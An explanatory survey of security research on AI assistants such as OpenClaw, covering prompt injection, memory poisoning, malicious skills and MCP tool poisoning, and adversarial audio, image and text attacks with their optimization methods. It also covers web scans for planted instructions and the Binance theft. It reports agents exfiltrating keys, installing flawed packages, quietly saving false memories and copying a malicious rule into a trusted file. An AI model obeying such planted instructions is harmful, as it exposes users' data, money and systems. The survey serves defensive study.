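Several Chinese companies sell or host their own versions of OpenClaw. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares the original with five of these versions on 205 test cases in 13 categories of hacking technique. Attacks succeeded 16.0% of the time on MiniMax's MaxClaw, 19.4% on OpenClaw, 29.6% on Volcano Engine's ArkClaw, 40.8% on Moonshot's KimiClaw, 49.5% on Zhipu's AutoClaw and 54.9% on Tencent's QClaw.

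Most of the cases tell the assistant to do something a hacker would do, such as map the local network or search for saved passwords. They measure how far an assistant will go once it is following an attacker's instructions, whether those come from an email or a poisoned memory. The assistants complied most often with requests to look around a system, which an administrator might also make.

The products use different models, so the ranking doesn't show which company wrote the safest harness. But OpenClaw and KimiClaw were both tested with Kimi-K2.5, and attempts to spread to other computers succeeded 8.3% of the time in OpenClaw and 66.7% in KimiClaw. Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to KimiClaw's looser limits and its greater ability to carry out long chains of steps.

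The Personalized Agent Security Bench (PASB) tests OpenClaw with 131 risky skills from OpenClaw's public registry, including some that send email or move money. In *From Assistant to Double Agent*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) put instructions in one tool's output and checked whether the assistant then called the skill the attacker wanted. With no defence, it did so in 34.2% to 66.8% of trials, depending on the model and the wording. Surrounding the prompt with protective text reduced this to between 10.5% and 22.0%.

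The benchmark also included attackers who could talk to the assistant directly. They changed a chosen entry in long-term memory 60.4% to 71.5% of the time, more often than they changed short-term memory. All three models in the benchmark (Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini) date from 2024, so its percentages are a poor guide to current assistants.

### Recommendations planted by advertisers

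Ordinary businesses already try to poison assistants' memories. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that some websites were doing this with "Summarize with AI" buttons. Like the Reprompt link, these buttons send a ready-made request to the reader's assistant. The request is for a summary of the page, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

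Microsoft's security researchers looked at 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of advertising copy for the assistant to remember. Free software for making these buttons is marketed as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

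A filter that checks web pages for planted instructions would miss this instruction because it arrives as the user's own message. The reader gets the summary they wanted, so they have little reason to check what the assistant saved. When they ask for investment advice weeks later, they are unlikely to connect the answer with a button on a blog. Microsoft adds that many of these sites have comment sections, and an assistant that trusts the site may also trust strangers' comments.

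Microsoft counted attempts to change memories, not how many succeeded. It says the results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier reports in Copilot. Most assistants let users view and delete saved memories, but users have to think to check them.

### From a stored sentence to an action

A planted memory does harm only if the assistant stores it, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured these steps separately. They used one language model to write attack templates and another to criticize the failures, until they had a template that worked across many documents. They then put it into news articles, legal filings, code and other texts that a user might give an assistant.

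The documents were paired with 500 false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs, and 200 that could change what an agent does, such as that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular address. The last column of the table shows how often the assistant acted on a memory of the second type when the memory was in its context and related to the user's new request.

| Model | Stored: preferences | Stored: actions | Acted on: actions |
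|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

Whether the planted memory was retrieved depended mostly on the subject of the request. A separate model that picked relevant memories chose the planted one for 94% to 98% of related requests for action, but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. When the researchers combined all three steps, attacks on actions succeeded for 3.0% to 66.0% of related requests, depending on the model, and attacks on preferences succeeded for 41.0% to 73.9%.

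Sonnet 4.6 usually refused to store a dangerous memory, but when one was already in its context, it acted on it 60% of the time. This is a good reason to check memories before saving them, as *MemSentry* (2026) proposes. The harness also affected GPT-5.5, which stored far fewer false memories when documents and the memory tool were presented in the style of Claude's or Gemini's software.

Warnings in the developer's instructions helped some models much more than others. An automatically refined warning cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored false preferences from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an adaptive attacker raised it back to 64.6%. With the same warning, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none under either attack.

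The team also tried 25 of its attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. The team had picked attacks that had already succeeded, so the results show that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is.

In these tests, the user gave the assistant the poisoned document. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, studied attacks by a stranger who can send only one email and never sees the reply. They trained a language model to write the emails by practising on their own copy of an assistant, and rewarded the model when the copy saved a false memory without mentioning it to the user.

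The trained model was tested on 56 new cases. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant saved the memory, did not mention it, and let it influence a later session. Attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on an assistant built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Sonnet 4.6.

Gadgil and colleagues, however, found it difficult to use outside content to make two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, overwrite their own memory files. But they describe this as an early exploration and give no success rate, whereas Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained a model for the purpose. The failure of a few handwritten attempts is therefore weak evidence that an assistant's memory is safe.

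For their main experiments, Gadgil and colleagues put malicious rules in the memory files themselves, then gave the agents ordinary tasks. A user could acquire such a rule by copying someone else's configuration file, which programmers often do. The team ran ten trials for each combination of model and attack:

| Planted rule | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add code that prints the user's private key | 80% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
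| Install a software package with known flaws | 100% | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Recommend a certain credit card | 10% | 0% | 40% | 100% |

The stronger models refused to expose a key but usually installed the flawed package, a step that looked like normal project setup. GPT-5.2's score of zero for the package is misleading because it accepted the rule and copied it into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace, but told the user to install the package.

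An agent can also resist a rule but leave it in place. Opus 4.7 recognized the credit card rule as a probable attack, ignored it and asked the user whether to delete it. After several sessions in a row, the rule remained in nine out of ten trials. A user who later switched to a weaker model would still have the rule in their files. Haiku 4.5, by contrast, deleted the credit card rule in four out of ten trials.

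Repeated sessions can also make an attack stronger. Haiku 4.5 obeyed the private key rule in 60% of first sessions and 100% of later ones. By then the project contained a program with the malicious code, so adding it again looked normal.

The design of an assistant's memory system affects how vulnerable it is to poisoning. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that assistants that save and retrieve memories more readily do better on long tasks but are also easier to poison. The *MemoryDojo* benchmark (November 2026) follows a single poisoned item through many sessions and finds large differences between memory systems in how often the item comes back and how far it spreads.

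### Malicious skills and tool descriptions

With a malicious skill, the attacker doesn't have to persuade the assistant to save anything, because the user installs the skill. *ClawdPwned*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, examined 2,556 OpenClaw skills and found 49 likely to be malicious. One shopping skill collected full credit card details and made purchases on its own. A job-application skill took LinkedIn passwords and login codes, a trading skill stole cryptocurrency wallet keys, and another wrote the attacker's text into the assistant's memory.

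The abstract also reports that 92.4% of these skills disclose sensitive information and 69.6% download and run outside code. Neither percentage matches a whole number of skills out of 49, so these figures are less reliable than the examples.

Assistants also get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect them to outside services. An MCP server supplies each tool's name, description and required inputs, and the harness adds these to the model's context. Planting instructions in a description is called tool poisoning. AI Central's *The Model Context Problem* explains that a tool can look like a calculator to the user while its description contains instructions for the model to read a private key and include it in the tool's input.

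The MCPTox benchmark tested tool poisoning in August 2025 with 1,312 malicious cases based on 45 real servers. Attacks succeeded in 72.8% of cases against the most vulnerable of its 20 agents, which used OpenAI's o1-mini. More capable models tended to do worse, apparently because they were better at following instructions. All of those models are now old, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist injections.

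MCP tools can also change after the user has approved them. Many users set their software to fetch the latest version of a server each time the assistant starts, so a tool that was harmless when approved can be malicious the next time it loads. Skills are usually files that stay the same until someone updates them. However, they are harder to monitor than MCP tools, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), which reports on research by Noma Security. A company can log each call to an MCP tool and its result. With a skill, it can see that the assistant loaded the instructions, but it can't easily tell which of them led to a later action.

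In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that Ox Security had analyzed 542,207 software components, including agent skills, MCP servers and packages from two large code registries. Among the skills that Ox flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning and 44% contained instructions for the agent to send data out. None of the flagged skills ran code during installation, which is one of the behaviors that conventional security scanners check for. Among flagged MCP servers, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning and 16% ran code when installed or loaded.

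Comparing a tool with its earlier versions often won't help either, because 82% of the components Ox flagged were malicious in the first version it saw. And 67% ran on the publisher's own computers, where customers can't check the code. These percentages cover only flagged components, so they don't show what share of all skills or servers is dangerous.

### Why the counts of malicious skills differ

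Published counts of bad skills range from a few dozen to almost 40,000. They include those from *ClawdPwned* and from scans by SpiderRating (*State of MCP Security 2026*), Cisco (cited by Wang, Ba and colleagues) and Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks (described by Live in the Future). The security companies Koi (reported by gentic.news) and Snyk (reported in Obot AI's *The New Supply Chain Frontier*) have also done audits.

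| Audit | What it counted | Number | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiderRating | Confirmed malicious | 42 | 10,198 | 0.4% |
| *ClawdPwned* | Likely malicious | 49 | 2,556 | 1.9% |
| Snyk | Confirmed malicious | 76 | 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Koi | Malicious | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Cisco | At least one vulnerability | about 8,000 | about 31,000 | 26% |
| Unit 42 | Behaviour that doesn't match the description | 39,933 | 49,943 | 80% |

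Most of the difference comes from what each audit counted. A vulnerability is usually a programmer's mistake, and a skill may differ from its description simply because its author described it badly. Unit 42 attributed only 18.9% of the mismatches it found to hostile intent.

Some figures come from an automatic scan and others from a closer check afterwards. SpiderRating's scanner first flagged 552 skills, 13 times as many as SpiderRating later confirmed. The figure of 1,467 "malicious payloads" often cited from Snyk's study appears to be the source of its 36% "flaw rate", not a count of malicious skills, because it is 36.8% of the skills examined.

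The measured share of malicious skills also depends on when an audit is done, because one attacker can publish hundreds of them. A single campaign accounted for 335 of the 341 malicious skills that Koi found in January 2026. Without that campaign, Koi's figure would have been about 0.2%. All these audits count published skills, not installations, so a malicious skill that nobody downloaded counts as much as one with thousands of users.

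## Adversarial text, images and sound found by optimization

In most of the attacks described so far, a person or a language model wrote the planted instructions. An attacker can also compute an input by starting with a harmless picture or recording and adjusting it in small steps until the model gives the output the attacker wants. The result, called an adversarial example, can look or sound almost the same as the original, so the user has no reason to suspect it, and a filter that checks text for instructions may find none.

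### How an attacker computes an input

An attacker with a copy of the model looks for a change, δ, that solves this problem:

minimize L(f(x + δ, c), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

- x is the original picture or recording, stored as a list of numbers such as the color values of each pixel.
- δ is the list of amounts to add to those numbers.
- c is the rest of the context, including the user's request, which the attacker doesn't control.
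- f is the model, which gives a probability to every possible output.
- y is the output the attacker wants, such as a tool call that opens a certain website.
- L is the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability of y. It falls to zero as the model becomes certain to produce y.
- ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, often measured as the largest change to any one number, and ε is the limit on it. For a picture, a limit of 16/255 means that no color value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can move by more than 16.

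The attacker calculates the gradient, which shows how a slight increase in each number in the input would affect the loss. The attacker then moves every number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats the process, often thousands of times. Developers train models in much the same way, but they adjust the model instead of the input. Calculating the gradient requires "white-box" access, meaning the attacker can see the model's internal parameters.

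A change that works with one user request often fails with another. Attackers therefore collect many plausible requests and minimize the average loss over them. Certified robustness is a proof that no change smaller than ε can alter the output.

### Voice assistants from 2016 to 2019

Some early attacks on voice assistants fooled the speech-recognition model with sounds that people heard as noise or as something harmless. Others delivered an ordinary spoken command to the microphone in a form people couldn't hear.

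In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) attacked Google's speech recognition by garbling recorded commands through trial and error and keeping the versions it still recognized. Phones recognized the garbled "OK Google" 95% of the time, while human listeners understood it 22% of the time. The method failed for "call 911", which 94% of listeners understood but phones recognized only 40% of the time.

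The team did much better with white-box access to CMU Sphinx, an open-source recognizer. Listeners captured the meaning of a command in only one of 377 transcriptions. One command took 32 hours to compute because the program had to repeatedly play the sound through a loudspeaker and record it to correct for distortion.

In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) sent voice commands to microphones as ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear. They used a voice signal m(t) to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency f, giving s(t) = (1 + m(t)) cos(2πft). A perfect microphone would output only ultrasound, which the device's filter would remove, but a real microphone's output is closer to A·s + B·s², where A and B are constants. The squared term has a low-frequency part, B(1 + m)²/2, which includes the original voice as B·m(t). The filter therefore removes the ultrasound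 and leaves the command.

This worked on nearly all of the 16 types of device they tried, but only from 2 to 175 centimeters away. An Apple Watch recognized "turn on airplane mode" every time in an office but only 30% of the time at street noise levels. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), another team reported a range of more than three meters on an Android phone.

Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Audio Adversarial Examples* that an attacker could alter an existing recording so that a speech recognizer would transcribe it as any phrase the attacker chose. They picked ten false transcriptions for each of 100 recordings and got DeepSpeech, an open-source recognizer, to produce every one. On average, the change was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, about the difference between a quiet room and a person talking. They could also make music transcribe as speech, using classical recordings,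 or make speech produce no transcription.

However, they fed the files directly to the model, and attacks of this kind did not yet work through a loudspeaker. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) hid the changes under louder sounds close to them in time and pitch, and confirmed with listeners that the changes were effectively imperceptible. They also made changes that survived simulated room acoustics, but did not demonstrate this in a real room.

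Light allowed attacks from much further away. In *Light Commands* (2020), Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues pointed a laser at a device's microphone and varied the laser's brightness in step with a recorded command. The small microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to light as if it were sound. With a 5-milliwatt laser, about as strong as a laser pointer, the team controlled a Google Home from 110 meters away. This was the full length of the test corridor, so the real limit may be higher. Attacks on phones needed a stronger laser and worked only from 5 to 10 meters. The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone but can attack through a closed window. The team disclosed the problem in November 2019.

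| Attack | What it exploits | Distance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled commands, 2016 (no access to the model) | Model | About 3 m | 60% recognized, against 85% of normal commands |
| Computed commands, 2016 (white-box) | Model | 0.5 m | 82 of 100 attempts |
| Ultrasound, 2017 | Microphone | 0.02–1.75 m | Nearly all devices tested |
| Altered recordings, 2018 (white-box) | Model | File sent directly | 100% |
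| Laser, 2019 | Microphone | Up to 110 m | Four commands, each recognized three times in a row |

Better speech recognition does not stop ultrasound or laser attacks, because the model receives a clear command and transcribes it correctly. Defences against them have to use the physical properties of the attack signal. EarArray, for example, relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound. It detected inaudible commands with 99% accuracy, according to *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023).

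Sugawara and colleagues found that covering a microphone's chip with opaque resin stopped the chip from responding to light, but the thin membrane that picks up sound still responded. They also shone the light on only one of each device's several microphones. A device could reject a command that its other microphones didn't detect, but none of those tested did so.

For garbled commands, Carlini and colleagues trained a classifier that detected their own attacks with 99.8% accuracy.

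### Assistants that take speech directly

Older voice assistants converted speech to text before deciding what to do. Many newer models take sound directly, so an altered recording can affect the model's decisions as well as its transcription. The attacker doesn't need to be near a microphone, because a user may ask an assistant to summarize a recorded meeting, or the assistant may fetch a voice message by itself, as OpenClaw can.

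Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, studied an attacker who controls only such a recording. Their method, AudioHijack, gets the model to begin its answer with a sentence containing the attacker's instruction, which the model then follows as if the user had given it. AudioHijack minimizes the sum of three terms:

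L_total = L_adv + α·L_pen + β·L_att

L_adv is the loss on the attacker's target sentence, averaged over a sample of user requests. L_pen measures how far the recording is from a copy of the original with a natural echo added, so that the changes sound like room acoustics. L_att penalizes the recording if it receives too little of the model's attention compared with the rest of the context. α and β set the weights of the last two terms.

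The team computed each attack with 100 user requests and tested it on 100 others. Across 13 openly available models, average success ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the kind of misbehavior. The exception was SpeechGPT, where attacks were less successful because it represents sound with only 1,000 different tokens, which gives an attacker less to adjust. Attacks computed with a single request worked much less well on other requests, succeeding between 18% and 65% of the time on the model tested.

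Three of the models could use tools. The most serious test was whether the attack could make them read the user's calendar and email it to the attacker. This worked 95% of the time on Ultravox and 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal, but only 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user for confirmation before sending.

The researchers also sent recordings to commercial voice models from Mistral and Microsoft Azure, and 41% to 65% of the attempts to misuse tools succeeded. They had picked recordings that worked on a related open model, so recordings not selected this way would succeed less often. All the open models were fairly small, with at most 9 billion parameters.

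A warning with examples of attacks usually lowered the attack success rate on Voxtral-Mini by less than seven percentage points. Asking the model to check whether its answer matched the user's request caught 28% of attacks. A detector based on the model's attention caught 93% of altered recordings, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were real attacks.

The team then tried an adaptive attacker who knew about this detector, the best of the defences, and made recordings that drew less of the model's attention. The detector now found only 69% of the recordings, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points.

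*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) used similar audio changes to jailbreak five models. The recordings sounded harmless but led the models to give harmful answers in an average of 60% to 78% of attempts.

### Pictures on the screen

Some assistants operate a computer by taking screenshots and deciding from them where to click or what to type. Anyone who can put a picture on the screen can affect these screenshots. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) computed "malicious image patches" that an attacker could hide in a desktop wallpaper or a social media post.

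The attacker can change only the picture, not the rest of the screen. Before the model sees a screenshot, other software marks its buttons and text and shrinks the image, so the change must survive both steps. The team built these limits into the search. They chose a complete short program as the target output so that the harness would run it without further planning by the model. One program filled the computer's memory, and another opened a pornographic website.

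A patch computed for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair, but never on a different screenshot. The team then computed patches using 12 requests and 12 screenshots at once. On requests and screenshots outside that set, these patches succeeded every time when the model always chose its most likely output, and 75% to 90% of the time with normal random variation. When the assistant had to open a browser and find the social media site first, success on new screenshots fell to between 38% and 67%.

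The picture was in a favorable position in these tests. It took up about a seventh of the screen, no icons covered it, and the malicious post was always first in the feed. The model was Llama 3.2 Vision, whose parameters anyone can download.

The attacker's picture may appear anywhere among the other products on a shopping site. Assistants often label the items on a page and choose one by its label, so "click 3" may select the attacker's product on one visit and a competitor's on the next. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) explains that many earlier attacks performed poorly because they ignored such changes in position and surroundings.

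Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, dealt with this by rearranging the page during the search and updating the target label each time. Their attack, WebMirage, also targets only the parts of the model's answer that the harness keeps. If the harness keeps only the action and the label, the attacker doesn't need to control the explanation before them. Leaving out the discarded parts cut the number of target tokens by 87.4%.

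WebMirage got the assistant to click on the attacker's item in 91.9% of cases on average, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier attack. In tests that continued to the end of the task, 86.9% of attempts led to the purchase, booking or choice of provider that the attacker wanted. Success was lowest on home services sites, where the pictures are smaller. The 91.9% average comes from page layouts that the attacker had used when optimizing the attack. All six models tested are now old.

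An attacker who owns the whole page can change more than one who controls only part of it. *WebInject* (2025) edits the source code to change pixels across the entire page.

Blurring, cropping or recompressing a screenshot may remove adversarial changes, but it also makes small text and buttons harder for the assistant to read. Similarly, Han and colleagues report that defences aimed at the WebMirage attack reduced its success only when they also made the assistant much worse at ordinary tasks. Three existing defences had little effect on the attack.

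Aichberger and colleagues suggest a separate checker that receives the user's request and the proposed action but never the picture, though they did not test it. This should catch an assistant that opens a pornographic site when asked to summarize the news. It would be less useful against WebMirage, because users expect a shopping assistant to click on products.

### Searching for text

Text is harder to optimize than images or sound. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but a model reads text as tokens from a fixed list, so each change has to replace one token with another. With a list of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, far too many to try.

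Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, made this search practical with a method called greedy coordinate gradient. It starts with a meaningless string and repeats four steps:

1. Use the gradient to estimate, for each position in the string, which replacement tokens would lower the loss most.
2. Choose a random sample of these replacements, each changing one token.
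3. Run the model on every changed string to measure its actual loss.
4. Keep the best string and start again from there.

The third step is necessary because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a token is a large one. Estimates from the gradient are therefore often wrong, but they narrow millions of possible replacements to few enough for the attacker to test. Some audio models also turn sound into tokens, and Chen and colleagues needed a special way to estimate the gradient for them.

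Zou and colleagues used their method for jailbreaks. They searched for a string that, when added to a forbidden request, made the model begin its answer by agreeing. For a prompt injection, the attacker can search for a string that makes the model produce a chosen tool call, then put that string in an email or web page.

The finished string usually looks like gibberish, so a filter can measure how improbable the text is and block anything far outside the normal range. The filter can also block unusual but legitimate text, such as computer code. An attacker can try to evade it by searching only for readable strings, but this leaves fewer to choose from. Another defense is to reword the text before the model reads it, which can make the string ineffective because its effect depends on the exact tokens.

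### When an attack transfers to another model

Attackers can't calculate gradients for closed commercial models, but they can compute an attack on an open model and hope that it transfers. Zou and colleagues made transfer more likely by searching for one string that worked on several requests and several open models at once. The resulting strings transferred to some commercial chatbots and worked much better against GPT-3.5 than against Claude 2. The researchers suggested that this was partly because one of their open models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

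An attack is also more likely to work if the model it was computed on shares parts with the target. Chen and colleagues computed adversarial recordings on the open model Voxtral-Mini and sent them to two of Mistral's commercial models. The success rate was 52% to 97% on the commercial version of Voxtral-Mini, and 14% to 65% on Voxtral-Small, which processes sound in the same way but has a different language model.

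Even closely related models can differ enough to stop an attack. Aichberger and colleagues computed one image patch that worked on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision but failed on a fourth. WebMirage did transfer to models not used in the search.

The length of the target may explain part of this difference. The image patch worked only if the model wrote a 33-token program exactly, while WebMirage needed only one click. Similarly, the lowest result on Voxtral-Small, 14%, was for recordings that had to make the model write a particular web link.

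Attacks written in plain language avoid most of these problems. They can work on any model that understands the language, so the attacker needs no gradients or similar open model. The text can also pass a filter that searches for gibberish. Ordinary sentences in emails and calendar invitations worked against Copilot and Gemini, which are closed commercial products. People can also read a refusal and immediately try a different excuse, which is one reason human red teams remain useful.

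Optimization works better than written instructions when the attacker can get a copy of the model, and an attacker can download any open model that an OpenClaw owner might pick. In the WebMirage tests, written instructions telling the assistant to choose the attacker's item worked only 5% to 10% of the time, though they followed a fixed template that a skilled person could probably have improved.

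## Attacks found outside the laboratory

Researchers built most of the attacks described so far to show what is possible. The exceptions are the malicious skills on ClawHub and the advertisers' "Summarize with AI" buttons. Finding out what attackers do in practice is harder, because outsiders can't search the private mail and documents that assistants read. The best counts of real attacks therefore come from public web pages.

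### Scans of the public web

In *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Google describes a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that stores a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Software first looked for stock phrases, such as ones that address the reader as an AI. Google's Gemini model then judged whether each phrase belonged on the page or was suspiciously out of place, and people checked the results. Most of the pages containing such phrases were articles about prompt injection.

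Many of the real instructions were pranks, such as telling assistants to change their tone. Others were meant to promote a business, add extra context to summaries, or keep AI systems away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. Several sites contained instructions to delete all the files on the user's computer. A small number of instructions were meant to steal data, but Google's example came from a site owner running an experiment. Google saw few signs that attackers had adopted the exfiltration methods researchers published in 2025.

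Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. It published no counts, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases. They checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages. These pages belonged to 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), or about one in 87,000.

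The sites' own operators wrote 80.6% of the instructions. People posting content such as job advertisements on someone else's platform wrote 17.6%, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts. Strangers therefore seem to have planted few of these instructions on other people's sites.

The team added results from two other search services, for a total of about 15,300 instructions. The most common one, with 3,504 copies, was a request for random numbers, which would spoil the output of software that collects text from the page. About 4,000 instructions were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to reveal whether a visitor was an AI, and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation.

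Khodayari and colleagues also tested the instructions on 13 models that were summarizing web pages. The models followed them in at most 8% of trials, a rate seen in smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate was 0.2% to 1.1%.

Both scans would miss some of the most dangerous attacks. They started by looking for known phrases, but the EchoLeak email and Miggo's calendar invitation were requests in ordinary English. Common Crawl also skips pages behind a login, which excludes most social media. A page that shows its instructions only to a particular assistant, like the one Ayush Paul built for Claude, would look harmless to Common Crawl's crawler.

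### Fraud, advertising and jokes

Security companies have found pages with more serious aims. In December 2025, Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 reported a page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it. Some used invisible or encoded text, and others repeated the instruction in several languages. One script added its instruction after the page had loaded, when a security scan might already have finished.

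This is the clearest case of attempted fraud on these pages, because the seller stood to make money and went to some trouble to hide the instructions. However, Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad checker in actual use.

In March 2026, Unit 42 published 12 cases and a breakdown of all the instructions it had detected. Of these, 28.6% were meant only to make the AI produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data, and 6.2% to make unauthorized payments. Unit 42 rates severity by the intended effect of an instruction, not by what happened. It rates a hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database as "critical", even though few assistants that read the page would have a database to delete.

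*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Mayur Sewani, describes ten pages found by the security company Forcepoint. The table shows some of the pages from both companies. The likely purposes are judgements based on the pages' wording and content.

| Page | What it tells the AI to do | Reported by | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a betting site | Recommend it as the only trusted site | Unit 42 | Fraud |
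| Library of 3D models | Donate through a payment link | Unit 42 | Money |
| Running blog | Buy a pair of shoes for $45 | Unit 42 | Money or a test |
| Spa in Costa Rica | Write only positive reviews | Unit 42 | Advertising |
| Personal website | Rate the owner "extremely qualified" | Unit 42 | Getting hired |
| Article about accessibility | Print "cabbage" five million times | Unit 42 | Annoying scrapers |
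| Blog footer | Credit the author and keep mentioning cows | Sewani | Advertising and a joke |
| Page with a hidden copyright notice | Refuse to discuss the page and write a poem about corn | Sewani | Deterring AI |

Neither company reports a victim for any of these pages. Sewani concludes that every attack ends with the AI carrying out a real action, but documents no payment, stolen key or deleted file. One of the ten pages contains a request for a secret key, but also an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the answer to a hacking puzzle. Another has an instruction labelled "AI funnies". Sewani thinks this label is a disguise, but the instruction may really be a joke.

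Both companies list the same page with instructions for an assistant to send $5,000 through PayPal, so adding their cases together would count it twice. Sewani calls it "a weaponized payload intended for immediate execution". It could also be a joke, and both companies sell protection against such pages.

The evidence that criminals have special tools for writing injections is weak. Sewani suspects a shared toolkit because the same wording appears on several sites, and Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions in their data. But site owners can copy a well-known phrase from each other without a tool. Google did find a long promotional instruction that seemed to come from automated marketing software, which suggests a market for such tools among advertisers.

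In August 2026, Ben Gibney called prompt injection a "field-deployed threat" in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*. The title refers to a Forcepoint laboratory test of a single email summarizer with no defences.

### The Binance theft

An AI tool played a part in the largest cryptocurrency theft in history. On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denied involvement.

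Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) relies on Binance's incident report, which traces the attack to June. An engineer on the team that maintained Binance's wallet systems was looking for an AI coding tool and installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. The attackers had advertised it above the real version in search results, a person familiar with the incident told The Straits Times (*Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack*). Binance replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers knew his role and his colleagues' names.

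In September, someone posing as a project director offered a different engineer a job. After two rounds of interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding assignment onto his work computer. The code contained malware that Binance's security software did not detect.

On October 20, the attackers used this computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' computers. One belonged to the engineer they had targeted in June, and on it they found a token that let them deploy software on Binance's systems.

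Nine days later, they logged in to the other engineer's computer with stolen credentials and ran a malicious script. According to Binance's early findings, they gained access to the service that signs transactions and used it to give their own program partial control of a wallet. The Straits Times reported that they moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes, and were still stealing nearly four hours after the first theft.

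Binance did not identify the AI tool or explain how the attackers used it to control the computers, according to Head Topics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* (the figure appears to be in Australian dollars). ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* attributes that control to a "flaw" in the tool, but the statement it quotes mentions only "compromised internal AI tooling".

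It is therefore unclear whether the theft involved prompt injection. The attackers may have planted text for the tool to read, exploited an ordinary software bug, or typed requests into the tool from the computer they already controlled. In that last case, the tool would have treated them as an authorized employee. Training its model to ignore planted instructions would not have helped, but limiting what the tool could do to other employees' computers might have. Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026).

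Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element in the attack. The attack also used a tampered installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, of which Segal said, "None of it required a model." The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that Binance had already stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, many using similar methods.

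Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said the attackers also used AI to analyze the company's systems faster and may have targeted 1,000 or more employees (The National's *Binance founder suggests security complacency before $6.3bn hack* (2026)). This is compatible with Segal's argument, because AI can speed up a step that people could complete without it.

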